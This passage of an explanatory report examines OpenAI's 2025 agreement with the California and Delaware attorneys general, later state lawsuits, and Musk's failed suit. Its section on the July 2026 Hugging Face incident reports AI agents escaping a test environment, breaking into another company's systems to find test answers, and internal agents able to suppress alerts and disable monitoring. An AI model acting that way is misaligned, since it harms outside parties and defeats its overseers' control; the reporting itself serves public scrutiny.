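The rule on safety and security decisions departs furthest from public benefit corporation law. For these decisions, OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation sets aside the usual duty to balance interests under section 362(a) of Delaware's corporation law. It relies on section 141(a), which lets a certificate change how a board exercises its powers.

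However, the agreement does not define a safety or security issue, except to say that the term includes everything the Safety and Security Committee does. By September 2026 OpenAI had not published its own interpretation. The timing of a model's release, for example, affects both safety and revenue, and if directors treat it as a commercial question, they can weigh profit.

The Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk or stop a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The agreement also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over safety and security actions.

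That right must be "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization, but the September 2024 board resolution that set out the committee's authority is still secret. OpenAI must give the contract to California's attorney general but does not have to publish it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, though he can attend all its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The agreement does not bar the other members from the company's board, so company directors can outvote him.

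**Appointing directors and protecting that power.** Besides appointing the company's directors, the Foundation must give written approval before the company takes any of six steps:

- changing its corporate governance guidelines
- changing its mission
- selling the company or a material part of its assets
- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other shares that can vote on directors, with an exception for some Class B shares
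- amending its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the Class N holder

These approvals make it hard for investors to dilute the Foundation's control without its agreement, but they don't prevent the Foundation's board from giving up that control.

Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one director besides the committee's chair had to serve only on the nonprofit Foundation's board. The agreement allows all the other Foundation directors to sit on the company's board too. Those who do must take annual training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, which is odd because these directors are supposed to oversee the company.

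A majority of the company's directors must also be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. But the board itself decides who qualifies. *Obsolete* noted when the restructuring closed that Bret Taylor, Adebayo Ogunlesi and Adam D'Angelo ran businesses that were OpenAI customers or could benefit from its commercial activity. Excluding those three and Altman, the chief executive, would leave four independent directors out of eight, one short of a majority.

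**Support for the Foundation.** The company must give the Foundation the staff, research, technology and other help it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. This could be one of the most useful terms, since a committee of part-time directors can hardly check a frontier laboratory's work without expert help. Almost a year later, however, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company.

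**Notice to the states.** The Foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware gets the same notice of all of these except a headquarters move. The notice period begins only once California has all the material facts. Changes to the safety committee's authority require only "advance notice", with no minimum period.

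Members of the Foundation's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available to meet with the California attorney general's office twice a year, and the company's senior staff must be available every quarter. These meetings give the office information about OpenAI that it would not otherwise receive regularly, but it has no duty to share that information with the public.

OpenAI agreed to keep both headquarters in California unless this conflicted with the Foundation's ability to advance its mission or with either board's duties under Delaware law. Either board could therefore argue that its duties required a move, and California would have three weeks to respond.

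OpenAI also agreed to keep working to reduce risks to teenagers and others, though the agreement does not specify any measures.

### What happens if OpenAI breaks the agreement

Not For Private Gain quoted Jennings as warning that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". A court order would have strengthened her position there, because a judge can punish a company for contempt if it violates an order. If OpenAI breaks its promises to the state of California, California's attorney general must first bring a case in San Francisco and prove the breach.

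The memorandum includes no fines and no procedure for reversing the recapitalization. A judge could presumably order OpenAI to keep a specific promise, such as appointing another separate director, but a vaguer one, such as providing "reasonable" resources, would be harder to enforce. The memorandum is also between the attorney general and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, not OpenAI Group. If the company broke a term, the state would probably have to make the Foundation use its own powers and contracts to correct the breach.

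If Bonta later learned that OpenAI had withheld something material from him, he could try to challenge the recapitalization itself. But by then investors would have bought and sold shares assuming it was valid, and a judge might well hesitate to undo it.

The attorneys general can also sue under ordinary charity law. If the Foundation's directors refused to remove a company director who was undermining the mission, or allowed the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons, the state could accuse them of breaching their duties. Proving their motives would be hard. Not For Private Gain urged the states to require written records of the safety committee's reasoning at the time of each important decision, but the agreement does not require them.

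The agreement lasts until both sides consent in writing to end it. OpenAI can't end it alone, but a future attorney general could agree to release the company, and the text doesn't require public notice or a judge's approval first.

### Limited staff and local interests

Few state attorneys general have the money or inclination to police charities aggressively, as Brody observed in the *Indiana Law Journal*. Even in the OpenAI review, which received exceptional attention, Delaware needed an outside law firm and an investment bank. Under the agreement, California can hire experts to examine the major changes that require 21 days' notice. The Foundation must pay for them, although the company is far better placed to do so. The agreement provides no such money for routine supervision, which includes reading the annual report and asking whether the safety committee is doing its job.

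Elected officials have other reasons to care about a company of this size. Six of the nine introductory paragraphs in California's memorandum are about OpenAI's value to the state or its ties there, including its thousands of jobs, future tax revenue and "over a billion dollars of positive economic impact". Bonta's public statement listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets. In Delaware, Senator Coons's office praised the deal for reinforcing the state's position "at the forefront of corporate governance".

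The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the restructuring. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had no concrete plans to move, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. Altman later wrote that he had assured Bonta the company would not "threaten to leave if sued". *Obsolete* argued that this contradicted what executives had told the *Journal*, though the newspaper's sources were anonymous.

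Moving its headquarters out of California would probably not have freed OpenAI from Bonta's supervision, because the state's law also covers out-of-state charities that do business there. But California would have lost jobs and tax revenue. Keeping the headquarters in the state also has a legitimate supervisory purpose, because it leaves less room to dispute California's authority. Still, OpenAI's nonprofit exists to benefit all of humanity, and most people gain nothing from the location of its offices. No public evidence shows that Bonta gave up a safety condition to keep the company in the state, but this is difficult to rule out because the negotiations were private.

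### Blue Cross of California and the Hershey Trust

In the 1990s Blue Cross of California, then a nonprofit health insurer, moved assets into a for-profit subsidiary. It eventually gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations, according to CalMatters. The state's Department of Corporations led the negotiations. It licensed health plans at the time, which gave it a form of leverage that neither attorney general had over OpenAI.

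Public Citizen had this model in mind when it asked the states to make OpenAI's business pay for its independence from the nonprofit. Robert Weissman, Public Citizen's co-president, wanted the money to go to a nonprofit entirely separate from the company, and in October 2024 he estimated that control was worth at least $30 billion. OpenAI's lawyers rejected the comparison, arguing that the OpenAI nonprofit was not converting or giving up control.

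The Blue Cross settlement moved the insurer's charitable wealth to new foundations that could spend it without answering to the insurer but did not run the insurance business. OpenAI's Foundation received far more money and kept the power to choose the company's directors, but almost all its own directors also sit on the company's board. Money it can spend independently may be enough for a charity that mainly funds health care. OpenAI's mission concerns how a company builds and releases AI, so making grants could not replace control of the company. Robert Ross, who used to run the California Endowment, one of the two Blue Cross foundations, served on the commission that advised OpenAI on its charitable work.

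The chocolate maker Milton Hershey put his fortune in a trust for a school for poor children. In 2002 the trust still held most of the votes in Hershey Foods, and its trustees wanted to sell the company and spread the money among other investments. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, asked a county court to stop them because a sale could harm the town and its workers. The judge issued a temporary injunction that September. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing-gum company Wrigley, and an appeals court upheld the injunction in *In re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002).

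Fisher's success shows that an attorney general can stop a charity from selling control of a business, even at a high price. But the trust's purpose was to educate children, and owning a chocolate company served that purpose mainly by producing income. The case for keeping control was stronger at OpenAI, where controlling the business was the nonprofit's main way of carrying out its mission. The Hershey case is also a warning about local politics, since Fisher's argument centered on the community around the factory rather than the children the trust served. Fisher had to defend that argument before a judge, while Jennings and Bonta never had to explain in court why their terms were good enough.

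### Labs that were never charities

The attorneys general won these conditions using legal authority that applies only to charitable assets. In May 2025 OpenAI's lawyers described Musk's xAI as a PBC incorporated in Nevada and based in Texas, with no charitable mission. A company like that can drop its stated public benefit without giving an attorney general a claim under charity law.

Having a nonprofit among a lab's shareholders would change this only slightly. The state could stop the nonprofit from selling its shares too cheaply or using the proceeds for private gain. But it could not direct the lab, because the state can supervise a business only through the nonprofit's own powers, and this nonprofit would have no control over the lab. Not For Private Gain made this point about OpenAI's original plan, which would have left the nonprofit rich but without authority over the company.

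Delaware's attorney general can ask the Court of Chancery to revoke the charter of a corporation that abuses its powers, and the court can then wind up the corporation's affairs (Delaware Code, title 8, section 284, *Revocation or forfeiture of charter; proceedings*). Judges rarely do this, and only for severe and continual crimes, according to Open Casebook's *Corporate Death Penalty* (2024). Its example is Backpage, a website that repeatedly carried advertisements for prostitution and child exploitation and lost its Delaware registration under a similar law for limited liability companies. A lab that merely puts profit ahead of its stated mission is very unlikely to meet that standard.

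Attorneys general can still investigate such a lab for deceiving or endangering consumers, as they can any other business. After OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems in July 2026, a coalition of attorneys general demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Consumer law lets a state act against particular harms, but not decide who appoints a company's directors.

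## What the states have done since the agreement

By October 2026, a year after the agreement, OpenAI had kept the promises that were easy to verify, but much of the agreement is carried out in private. California was already investigating the company over a cyberattack by its own AI agents. Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16 under consumer protection and public nuisance law, which apply to every AI developer, rather than under the conditions he had negotiated a year earlier.

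### What outsiders could check

In September 2026, the campaign Not For Private Gain compared 20 of OpenAI's commitments with what was publicly known. It rated five compliant and eight "presumed compliant", usually because no outsider had seen signs of a breach. It considered three potentially noncompliant: the rule that directors consider only the mission in safety decisions, the company's duty to give the Foundation staff and resources, and the requirement that most directors be independent. It rated one commitment partly met and left three open.

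The public can see that OpenAI is keeping four of the five confirmed commitments. Its headquarters are still in San Francisco, its Charter is still online, its mission has not changed, and the Foundation still holds the Class N stock. The fifth is the Safety and Security Committee's power to halt a release. Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said nobody had pushed back.

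Kolter's testimony is the best public evidence that the committee does real work. But the committee existed before the agreement, and OpenAI has not disclosed when the delays happened, which models they affected or how long they lasted. The delays may therefore have had nothing to do with the agreement.

The Foundation's other oversight work has produced fewer visible results. It made its first full-time hires in March 2026, almost five months after the recapitalization, and still had no chief executive in September. Its known hires worked on grants and general operations. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, gave OpenAI's view that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and the Foundation is a "grantmaking organization". That accurately describes the Foundation's spending. It awarded about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, according to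 the tax filing quoted by Slashdot, and planned to spend at least $1 billion in the year from March 2026. But Taylor's description omits the Foundation's responsibility under the agreement for supervising the company's safety decisions.

The company must also publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The first was due around the end of October 2026. OpenAI had not published one when Not For Private Gain wrote in September, and there was no sign of one by early December. This requirement is easier to check than most of the agreement's terms, which leave room for argument about whether OpenAI has met them.

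### A second separate director

On September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the agreement's deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, to the Foundation's board. He became the second director, after Kolter, to serve on that board but not the company's.

The other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. They include two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026. Not For Private Gain noted that the companies these two run are customers significant enough for OpenAI to profile on its website.

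Christiano and Kolter can ask for records, put objections in the minutes and alert the attorneys general, but they can't outvote nine colleagues. The attorneys general had asked for only one director besides Kolter, and OpenAI supplied one. If the boards still overlap too much, the agreement's terms are at fault.

### Deals with companies that OpenAI's leaders partly own

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit drew attention to OpenAI's business with companies in which its leaders have a financial interest. The largest deal is a $20 billion contract with the chip company Cerebras, signed about two months after the agreement. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held shares in Cerebras. OpenAI was also in talks to buy power from Helion Energy, a fusion company in which Altman's stake was worth about $1.7 billion. Altman's stakes in about nine companies that do business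 with OpenAI were worth more than $2 billion in total. Taylor runs Sierra, a software company that is an OpenAI "Frontier Partner".

*OpenAI Report Card*, an October 2026 assessment by advocates, gives these figures and calls the dealings a pattern of "self-dealing". Stakes like these create conflicts of interest, but a conflict alone does not show wrongdoing. Companies often do business with firms their directors partly own. Judging the dealings requires knowing whether directors without a stake made the decision, with full information, and whether the terms were fair.

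The agreement was supposed to help with this by requiring a conflict-of-interest policy and three board committees made up entirely of independent directors. But OpenAI has not disclosed the policy's details, and Not For Private Gain could not confirm that the committees exist. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether D'Angelo, for example, stayed out of the decision on Cerebras.

EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of groups skeptical of AI, asked Bonta in May 2026 to investigate the Cerebras contract, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. The House Oversight Committee opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock market listings, to examine Altman's dealings before OpenAI goes public.

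### The advocates' report card

EyesOnOpenAI probably wrote the report card as well. The report card mentions a letter its writers sent Bonta in May 2026, and the coalition sent him one that month. According to the Economic Security Project, the coalition used the letter to ask for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of whether its governance protected well enough against conflicts. Two coalition members then called on the SEC to step in, in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status* (Aguilar and Bracy, 2026). The report card is therefore best read as an assessment by committed opponents of OpenAI's plans. Most of its facts are specific enough to check, and they support some of its verdicts better than others.

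On nonprofit control, the paper concluded that OpenAI met the agreement's minimum requirements "but not the intent". It is right that two of 11 directors is a small number, but less fair in saying that OpenAI acted "at the last minute", since seven weeks remained. The intent is also hard to establish, because the attorneys general could have insisted on a Foundation board with a separate majority but accepted much less.

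They say that OpenAI removed safety from its mission and "has dismantled safety teams since". This chronology is doubtful. The nonprofit dropped the word "safely" in its tax return for 2024, the year before the agreement. OpenAI closed the four teams they list over roughly two years, beginning before the agreement, and the agreement did not require it to keep any particular team. They also blame the Foundation for failing to staff its safety committee properly, although the agreement makes the company responsible for providing the resources.

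A low mark for safety has better support in what happened in July 2026.

### The Hugging Face incident

That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). They reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded the agents were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. OpenAI realized its own agents were responsible only days later, after Hugging Face had raised the alarm, and announced the incident on July 21.

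There had been warnings. On June 27, OpenAI's staff connected suspicious activity with the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On July 4 the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed testing three days later. The company later acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning had not been running on these tests.

Each of these was surely a decision about safety and security, the one area in which the agreement bars the company's directors from considering profit. But the rule applies only to directors, and there is no public evidence that any director took part in them or that the Safety and Security Committee heard about the earlier warnings. Even if a director had taken part, a state would have to show that the director considered profit. Not For Private Gain's label, "potentially noncompliant", seems about right, because the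 incident is strong evidence of poor safety practice but doesn't reveal much about what directors considered.

The committee's power to halt a release would not have helped either, because OpenAI had not released these models. The committee also oversees model development, which would cover testing, but a few part-time directors can supervise testing only if someone tells them what is happening. OpenAI later said the committee would oversee its investigation of the incident.

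Not For Private Gain found in September that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which guides its release decisions, was still the April 2025 version. That version predated the agreement and did not mention the committee's power to require changes or stop a release. OpenAI had said in August that it would update the framework and slow some training in the meantime.

### How the states turned to general law

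Most states have no special authority over OpenAI's nonprofit, but they can protect their residents from deceptive or dangerous businesses, and in 2026 many began to do so.

| Date in 2026 | Who acted | Form of action | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1 | Florida | Lawsuit | ChatGPT's risks to users, especially children |
| June 12 | 42 attorneys general | Joint investigation with a subpoena | User safety, personal data and child protection |
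| August | 15 states | Joint demand for information | The Hugging Face incident |
| October | Eight states | Lawsuits | Harm to children, dangerous medical advice, encouragement of suicide and violence |
| November 16 | California | Lawsuit | The Hugging Face incident and similar losses of control |

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, brought ten claims against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally. The claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, and Uthmeier seeks up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, 2026). Altman could therefore owe money himself, a risk he doesn't face under the 2025 agreement.

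The investigation by 42 attorneys general became public days after OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing (Stan, 2026, *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing*). The subpoena covered advertising, health data, efforts to keep users engaged, and models' tendency to flatter people, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). The timing may help the states, whose leverage in 2025 came from investors' deadlines. A company preparing to go public also has reason to settle, because it must tell buyers about serious legal threats.

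The August coalition was responding to the attack on Hugging Face. It had 15 states, according to City & State PA's *Sunday calls for transparency from OpenAI after unprecedented Hugging Face hack* (2026). Pennsylvania Attorney General Dave Sunday said that innovation "cannot come at the expense of public safety". In October, eight states sued over harm to ChatGPT's users. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model, according to Boone's Associated Press report, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

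Bonta announced his own investigation of the incident in September. He said he was also watching whether the wider industry obeyed state law on consumer protection, competition, data security, privacy and civil rights, according to Politico reporting relayed in Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). On September 30 he served OpenAI with a subpoena. *Rob Bonta* (Cheng, 2026) reported the same day that his team was "looking very closely" at both OpenAI and Anthropic. No charity controls Anthropic, so the powers Bonta used to negotiate with OpenAI in 2025 would be of little use there.

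### California's complaint

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group as defendants and lists two legal grounds on its first page.

The first is California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also alleges that the company broke its internal policies. For the fraud part of the claim, the state must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead people, but not that anyone at the company meant to deceive them.

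The other ground is **public nuisance**, an old legal claim against conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. States traditionally used it against hazards such as blocked roads and polluted water. Bonta applies it to the testing of AI models, arguing that a future loss of control could endanger any product or service that depends on a computer system. In his view, the public should not bear the cost of protecting itself from a company's unsafe experiments.

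To win an order against a nuisance, Bonta will need to convince the court that the danger continues. OpenAI can point to the more isolated testing environments, tighter internet restrictions and additional monitoring that it announced after the incident. Bonta's strongest answer is that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents during testing, but told his office there had been more than 80, according to Xinhua. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public did not know about more than 50 of them. But the figures may not be comparable, because a company could classify a brief, harmless escape as a loss of control without thinking it serious enough to publish. The state cannot easily check, since Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. He describes its response to his subpoenas as "a smattering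 of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

Bonta also uses OpenAI's own research against it. In October the company reported that agents it used internally could suppress alerts and turn off monitoring, and a month later it published a finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Other developers may conclude that publishing such results is risky, but staying silent would not be safe either, because Bonta also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public by disclosing too little.

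OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that Bonta appeared to be singling out the company over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to work with Bonta's office. On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. These assessments could give outsiders far better information than they have had so far. They are voluntary, but a judge could make similar checks compulsory.

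Pusateri has a point about the other labs, since models from Anthropic and Meta have also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during testing. Not For Private Gain, however, considered OpenAI's incident the most serious. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test. These facts would not defend OpenAI against a deception claim if it misdescribed its own safeguards, but they do suggest that the same legal theory could be used against other companies.

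Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the practices and remove the danger. He also wants restitution, any profits from the violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, each defendant would owe $200,000 in penalties, which is trivial for a company valued in the hundreds of billions. The court could instead count each misleading statement, or each person who received one, and reach a much larger sum. An order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably still matter more than the money.

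### Why he did not sue under the agreement

Neither claim on the complaint's first page is for breach of the 2025 agreement, and the opening paragraphs do not mention it. Bonta may still use the agreement as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. He could also bring violations of other laws into the case, because the Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful" business practice. For example, he could cite California's AI safety law, which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

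In September 2025, Bonta and Jennings promised to enforce safe deployment as part of OpenAI's charitable mission. The Hugging Face incident was a serious case in which Bonta could have tried that argument, so his choice of a different one is striking.

Bonta had good practical reasons to use general law rather than the agreement, which has no fines and does not bind the company directly. Under general law, he can sue the company directly over what it did and said, and ask for penalties as well as a court order.

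The agreement also did little to keep Bonta's office informed. It entitles the office to regular meetings with OpenAI's senior staff, and Not For Private Gain presumed that these were taking place. If so, Bonta did not learn everything he wanted to know from them, because he issued subpoenas and then accused the company of stonewalling. OpenAI did tell his office about the 80 incidents, but only after the office had begun to investigate.

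The agreement still matters because it determines who appoints the company's directors, which neither of Bonta's claims addresses. He may be saving a claim for breach for later, or he may not want to reopen a deal he approved himself. A judge might also find it easier to rule on misleading statements than on the duties of a charity that controls an AI company. But for dealing with a dangerous act by the company, general law was more useful to Bonta than the terms he had spent months negotiating.

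Bonta is also suing the Foundation, and any money he wins from it would come from charitable funds that he is responsible for protecting. In the opening paragraphs of his complaint, he groups it with the company as "OpenAI" and describes nothing that the Foundation did separately, so its lawyers may argue that it ran no tests.

### What a federal override would reach

Congress could override state AI laws, and how much of them would survive depends on the wording of the federal law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, which the Senate removed from the bill that July. The moratorium would have exempted general laws that imposed the same requirements on AI as on other systems with comparable functions.

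Under an override like that, claims that a company deceived its customers would probably survive, since a business that lies about its security breaks the same rule whatever it sells. A court order on how to isolate and monitor AI models would be more vulnerable, because OpenAI could argue that the state was using nuisance law to regulate AI without passing an AI law. A broader statute that barred any state claim over harm from an AI model could end the negligence and nuisance cases. Federal consumer law would still apply, and the Federal Trade Commission has begun to use it. In October 2026, the commission demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and safeguards.

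A federal law overriding state AI regulation would be less likely to affect charity law, which governs a nonprofit's assets and directors whatever its business. The 2025 agreement has the further advantage that OpenAI accepted its terms voluntarily. If Congress did override state AI safety laws, the Foundation's safety committee and the rule against considering profit might be among the few safety conditions won by a state to remain in force, though they would cover only one company.

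Consumer protection, public nuisance and negligence law apply to any lab that does business in a state or harms people there, whether it is a nonprofit, a PBC or an ordinary corporation. These laws give states limited leverage over companies that advertise a public mission, but do not require companies to have one. A lab that wins customers by promising to put safety first, and then fails to do so, could face a deception claim, though it can reduce that risk by promising less. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second safety framework to comply with California and European rules, and Not For Private Gain found it weaker than the first. The first framework commits OpenAI to working with outside evaluators, while under the second OpenAI only "may solicit and obtain input".

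## Why private lawsuits have not settled the matter

Most people who think a charity has abandoned its purpose cannot take it to court. Elon Musk, who had given OpenAI tens of millions of dollars, reached trial but lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. In November, four nonprofits instead sued OpenAI and four competitors under a law that covers any business.

### Who may sue over a charity's purpose

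The named beneficiaries of a private trust can sue if the trustee misuses the money. The beneficiaries of a charitable trust have no standing (the legal right to bring the claim), and donors usually don't either unless the trust gives it to them, according to CALI's legal casebook *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*. Shareholders in a public benefit corporation (PBC) have a narrow right to sue, but it concerns the company's duties, not a charity's.

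Without this rule, anyone on earth could sue a nonprofit like OpenAI's, which exists to benefit all of humanity. The nonprofit would spend charitable money on lawyers to handle the constant litigation that worried the Delaware court in the Howard Hughes case, and rival plaintiffs could demand opposite things in the name of the same mission.

A breach of charitable trust can go unchallenged if the attorney general does not act. California reduces this risk by letting some insiders sue. Section 5142 of its Corporations Code lists who may bring a claim, though OpenAI could dispute whether the list applies to a Delaware nonprofit.

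| Who | Right to sue under California's rules | At OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Yes | Negotiated the 2025 agreement instead |
| Current directors and officers | Yes | No public sign that any has sued |
| Donors | Only with a contractual or property interest in the gift, or a right to get it back | OpenAI disputed Musk's standing |
| A person the attorney general authorizes | Yes, on the state's behalf | No public sign of an authorization |
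| Members of the public | No | Can only petition the attorney general |

Directors are the most promising plaintiffs on this list because they can see what happens inside the charity. In *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), most of a college's trustees wanted to stop teaching osteopathy and teach conventional medicine. The California Supreme Court let a minority of the trustees sue, partly because an attorney general may not learn of wrongdoing inside a charity or have time to pursue it. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who has already sued can continue after losing her seat.

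If these rules apply to OpenAI, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two directors who sit only on the Foundation's board, could sue the other nine. A director who resigns or loses a seat before suing has no such right. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, lost their seats when he returned.

Donors do better in court when they put their conditions in writing. In 2005 a California appeals court allowed a foundation to sue UCLA's fundraising arm over a $1 million gift for a medical professorship, because the two had agreed on conditions for the gift. Musk had no comparable contract with OpenAI.

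### How Musk reached a trial

Musk first sued in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that case, and filed a new one in federal court on August 5. He began with 26 claims. In May 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the three he had brought on the nonprofit's behalf, because he had no standing to represent it. Two claims remained by the end of the trial: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, a claim that someone has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to another.

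Most reports put Musk's donations at $38 million, while The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* gives about $44 million. Musk claimed he gave the money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. If so, the gifts might have created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers answered that he gave the money without conditions.

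In March 2025 the judge refused to halt the restructuring while the case continued, because she considered it a toss-up whether the donations had created a trust. If they had, she wrote, "the balance of equities would certainly tip toward plaintiffs" (Fortune, 2025). No judge came closer to accepting the argument against OpenAI's original plan.

In its motion to end the case before trial, OpenAI (2025) argued that Musk had no standing to sue because his cash donations had passed through an intermediary. It added that even a direct donor would have no standing. In January 2026 the judge rejected the intermediary argument and let the case go to a jury. The ruling gives future donors some encouragement, but a trial judge's order does not bind other courts.

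Musk then changed what he was asking for. A brief by OpenAI (2026), which naturally presents him in a bad light, recounts that in January he sought more than $100 billion from the OpenAI nonprofit for himself. On April 7, about three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead. He also wanted the court to:

- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from their jobs
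- undo the October 2025 recapitalization
- supervise "any future product release, capital raise, or corporate transaction"

OpenAI objected that Musk was again trying to sue on the nonprofit's behalf, which the judge had already ruled he could not do. A payment to Musk would have taken money from the charity he said he was defending, but if he asked for the charity to be paid, he was making a claim that belonged to the charity. Any donor who sues over a charity's conduct faces this problem, but an attorney general does not.

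The request for a court to remove Altman as a director raised a similar problem. OpenAI argued that under section 5223 of California's Corporations Code, only a director, a minimum number of the charity's members or the attorney general can make such a request. The OpenAI nonprofit's only members are its directors, so if the section applies, the attorney general is the only one outside the board who can ask.

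### What the jury decided

After a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors unanimously found on May 18, 2026, that Elon Musk had sued too late. They deliberated for less than two hours, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it the same day and dismissed Musk's claims, including one against Microsoft for assisting the alleged breach.

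Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust, so his federal suit was on time only if that period began in August 2021 or later. He testified that he did not understand how far OpenAI had moved from its nonprofit mission until 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI replied that it had publicly created its for-profit company and taken Microsoft's first $1 billion in 2019. The Daily Journal reported that the judge had twice declined to decide between these accounts herself because the answer depended on disputed facts.

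The jury never considered whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had broken one, or whether the two men had enriched themselves at the charity's expense. No appeals court has ruled on whether a donor to a nonprofit AI lab can challenge its restructuring.

The verdict also leaves open whether the recapitalization was lawful. The finding that Musk sued too late concerned earlier events. The recapitalization closed in October 2025, more than a year after he sued, so that finding does not settle whether a claim about it would also be too late. Musk had done little to raise that claim. He did not try to stop the final recapitalization before it closed, and his own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, testified that his concern was with "earlier" restructurings.

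Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he has, and there was no public sign of a ruling by early December 2026. An appeal would be difficult because appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The judge said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's conclusion and that she had been prepared "to dismiss on the spot" (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk would probably need to show that she made a legal error, for example in telling the jury when the three years began.

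### Can a charity wait out its critics?

Musk called the result "a precedent to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. In a post quoted by The Decoder (2026), he insisted that Altman and Brockman had stolen a charity and that "the only question is WHEN they did it".

A charity can change in small steps that each seem compatible with its mission. In 2019 a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI and profits were capped, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to prove that OpenAI had abandoned anything. If the same donor waited until the direction was obvious, OpenAI could answer that the important step had happened years earlier. The time limit for suing therefore favors a charity that moves slowly and reassures its donors along the way.

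But the time limit on suing gives little protection to a charity that acts in secret, because the jury had to decide what Musk knew or should have known. There are also good reasons to have a limit. By 2026, employees and investors had spent years working for and funding a company whose structure was public. OpenAI warned that undoing the recapitalization would "unsettle the expectations of numerous parties". That argument is stronger for employees, and for investors who bought shares after the closing, than for investors who had made the restructuring a condition of their funding.

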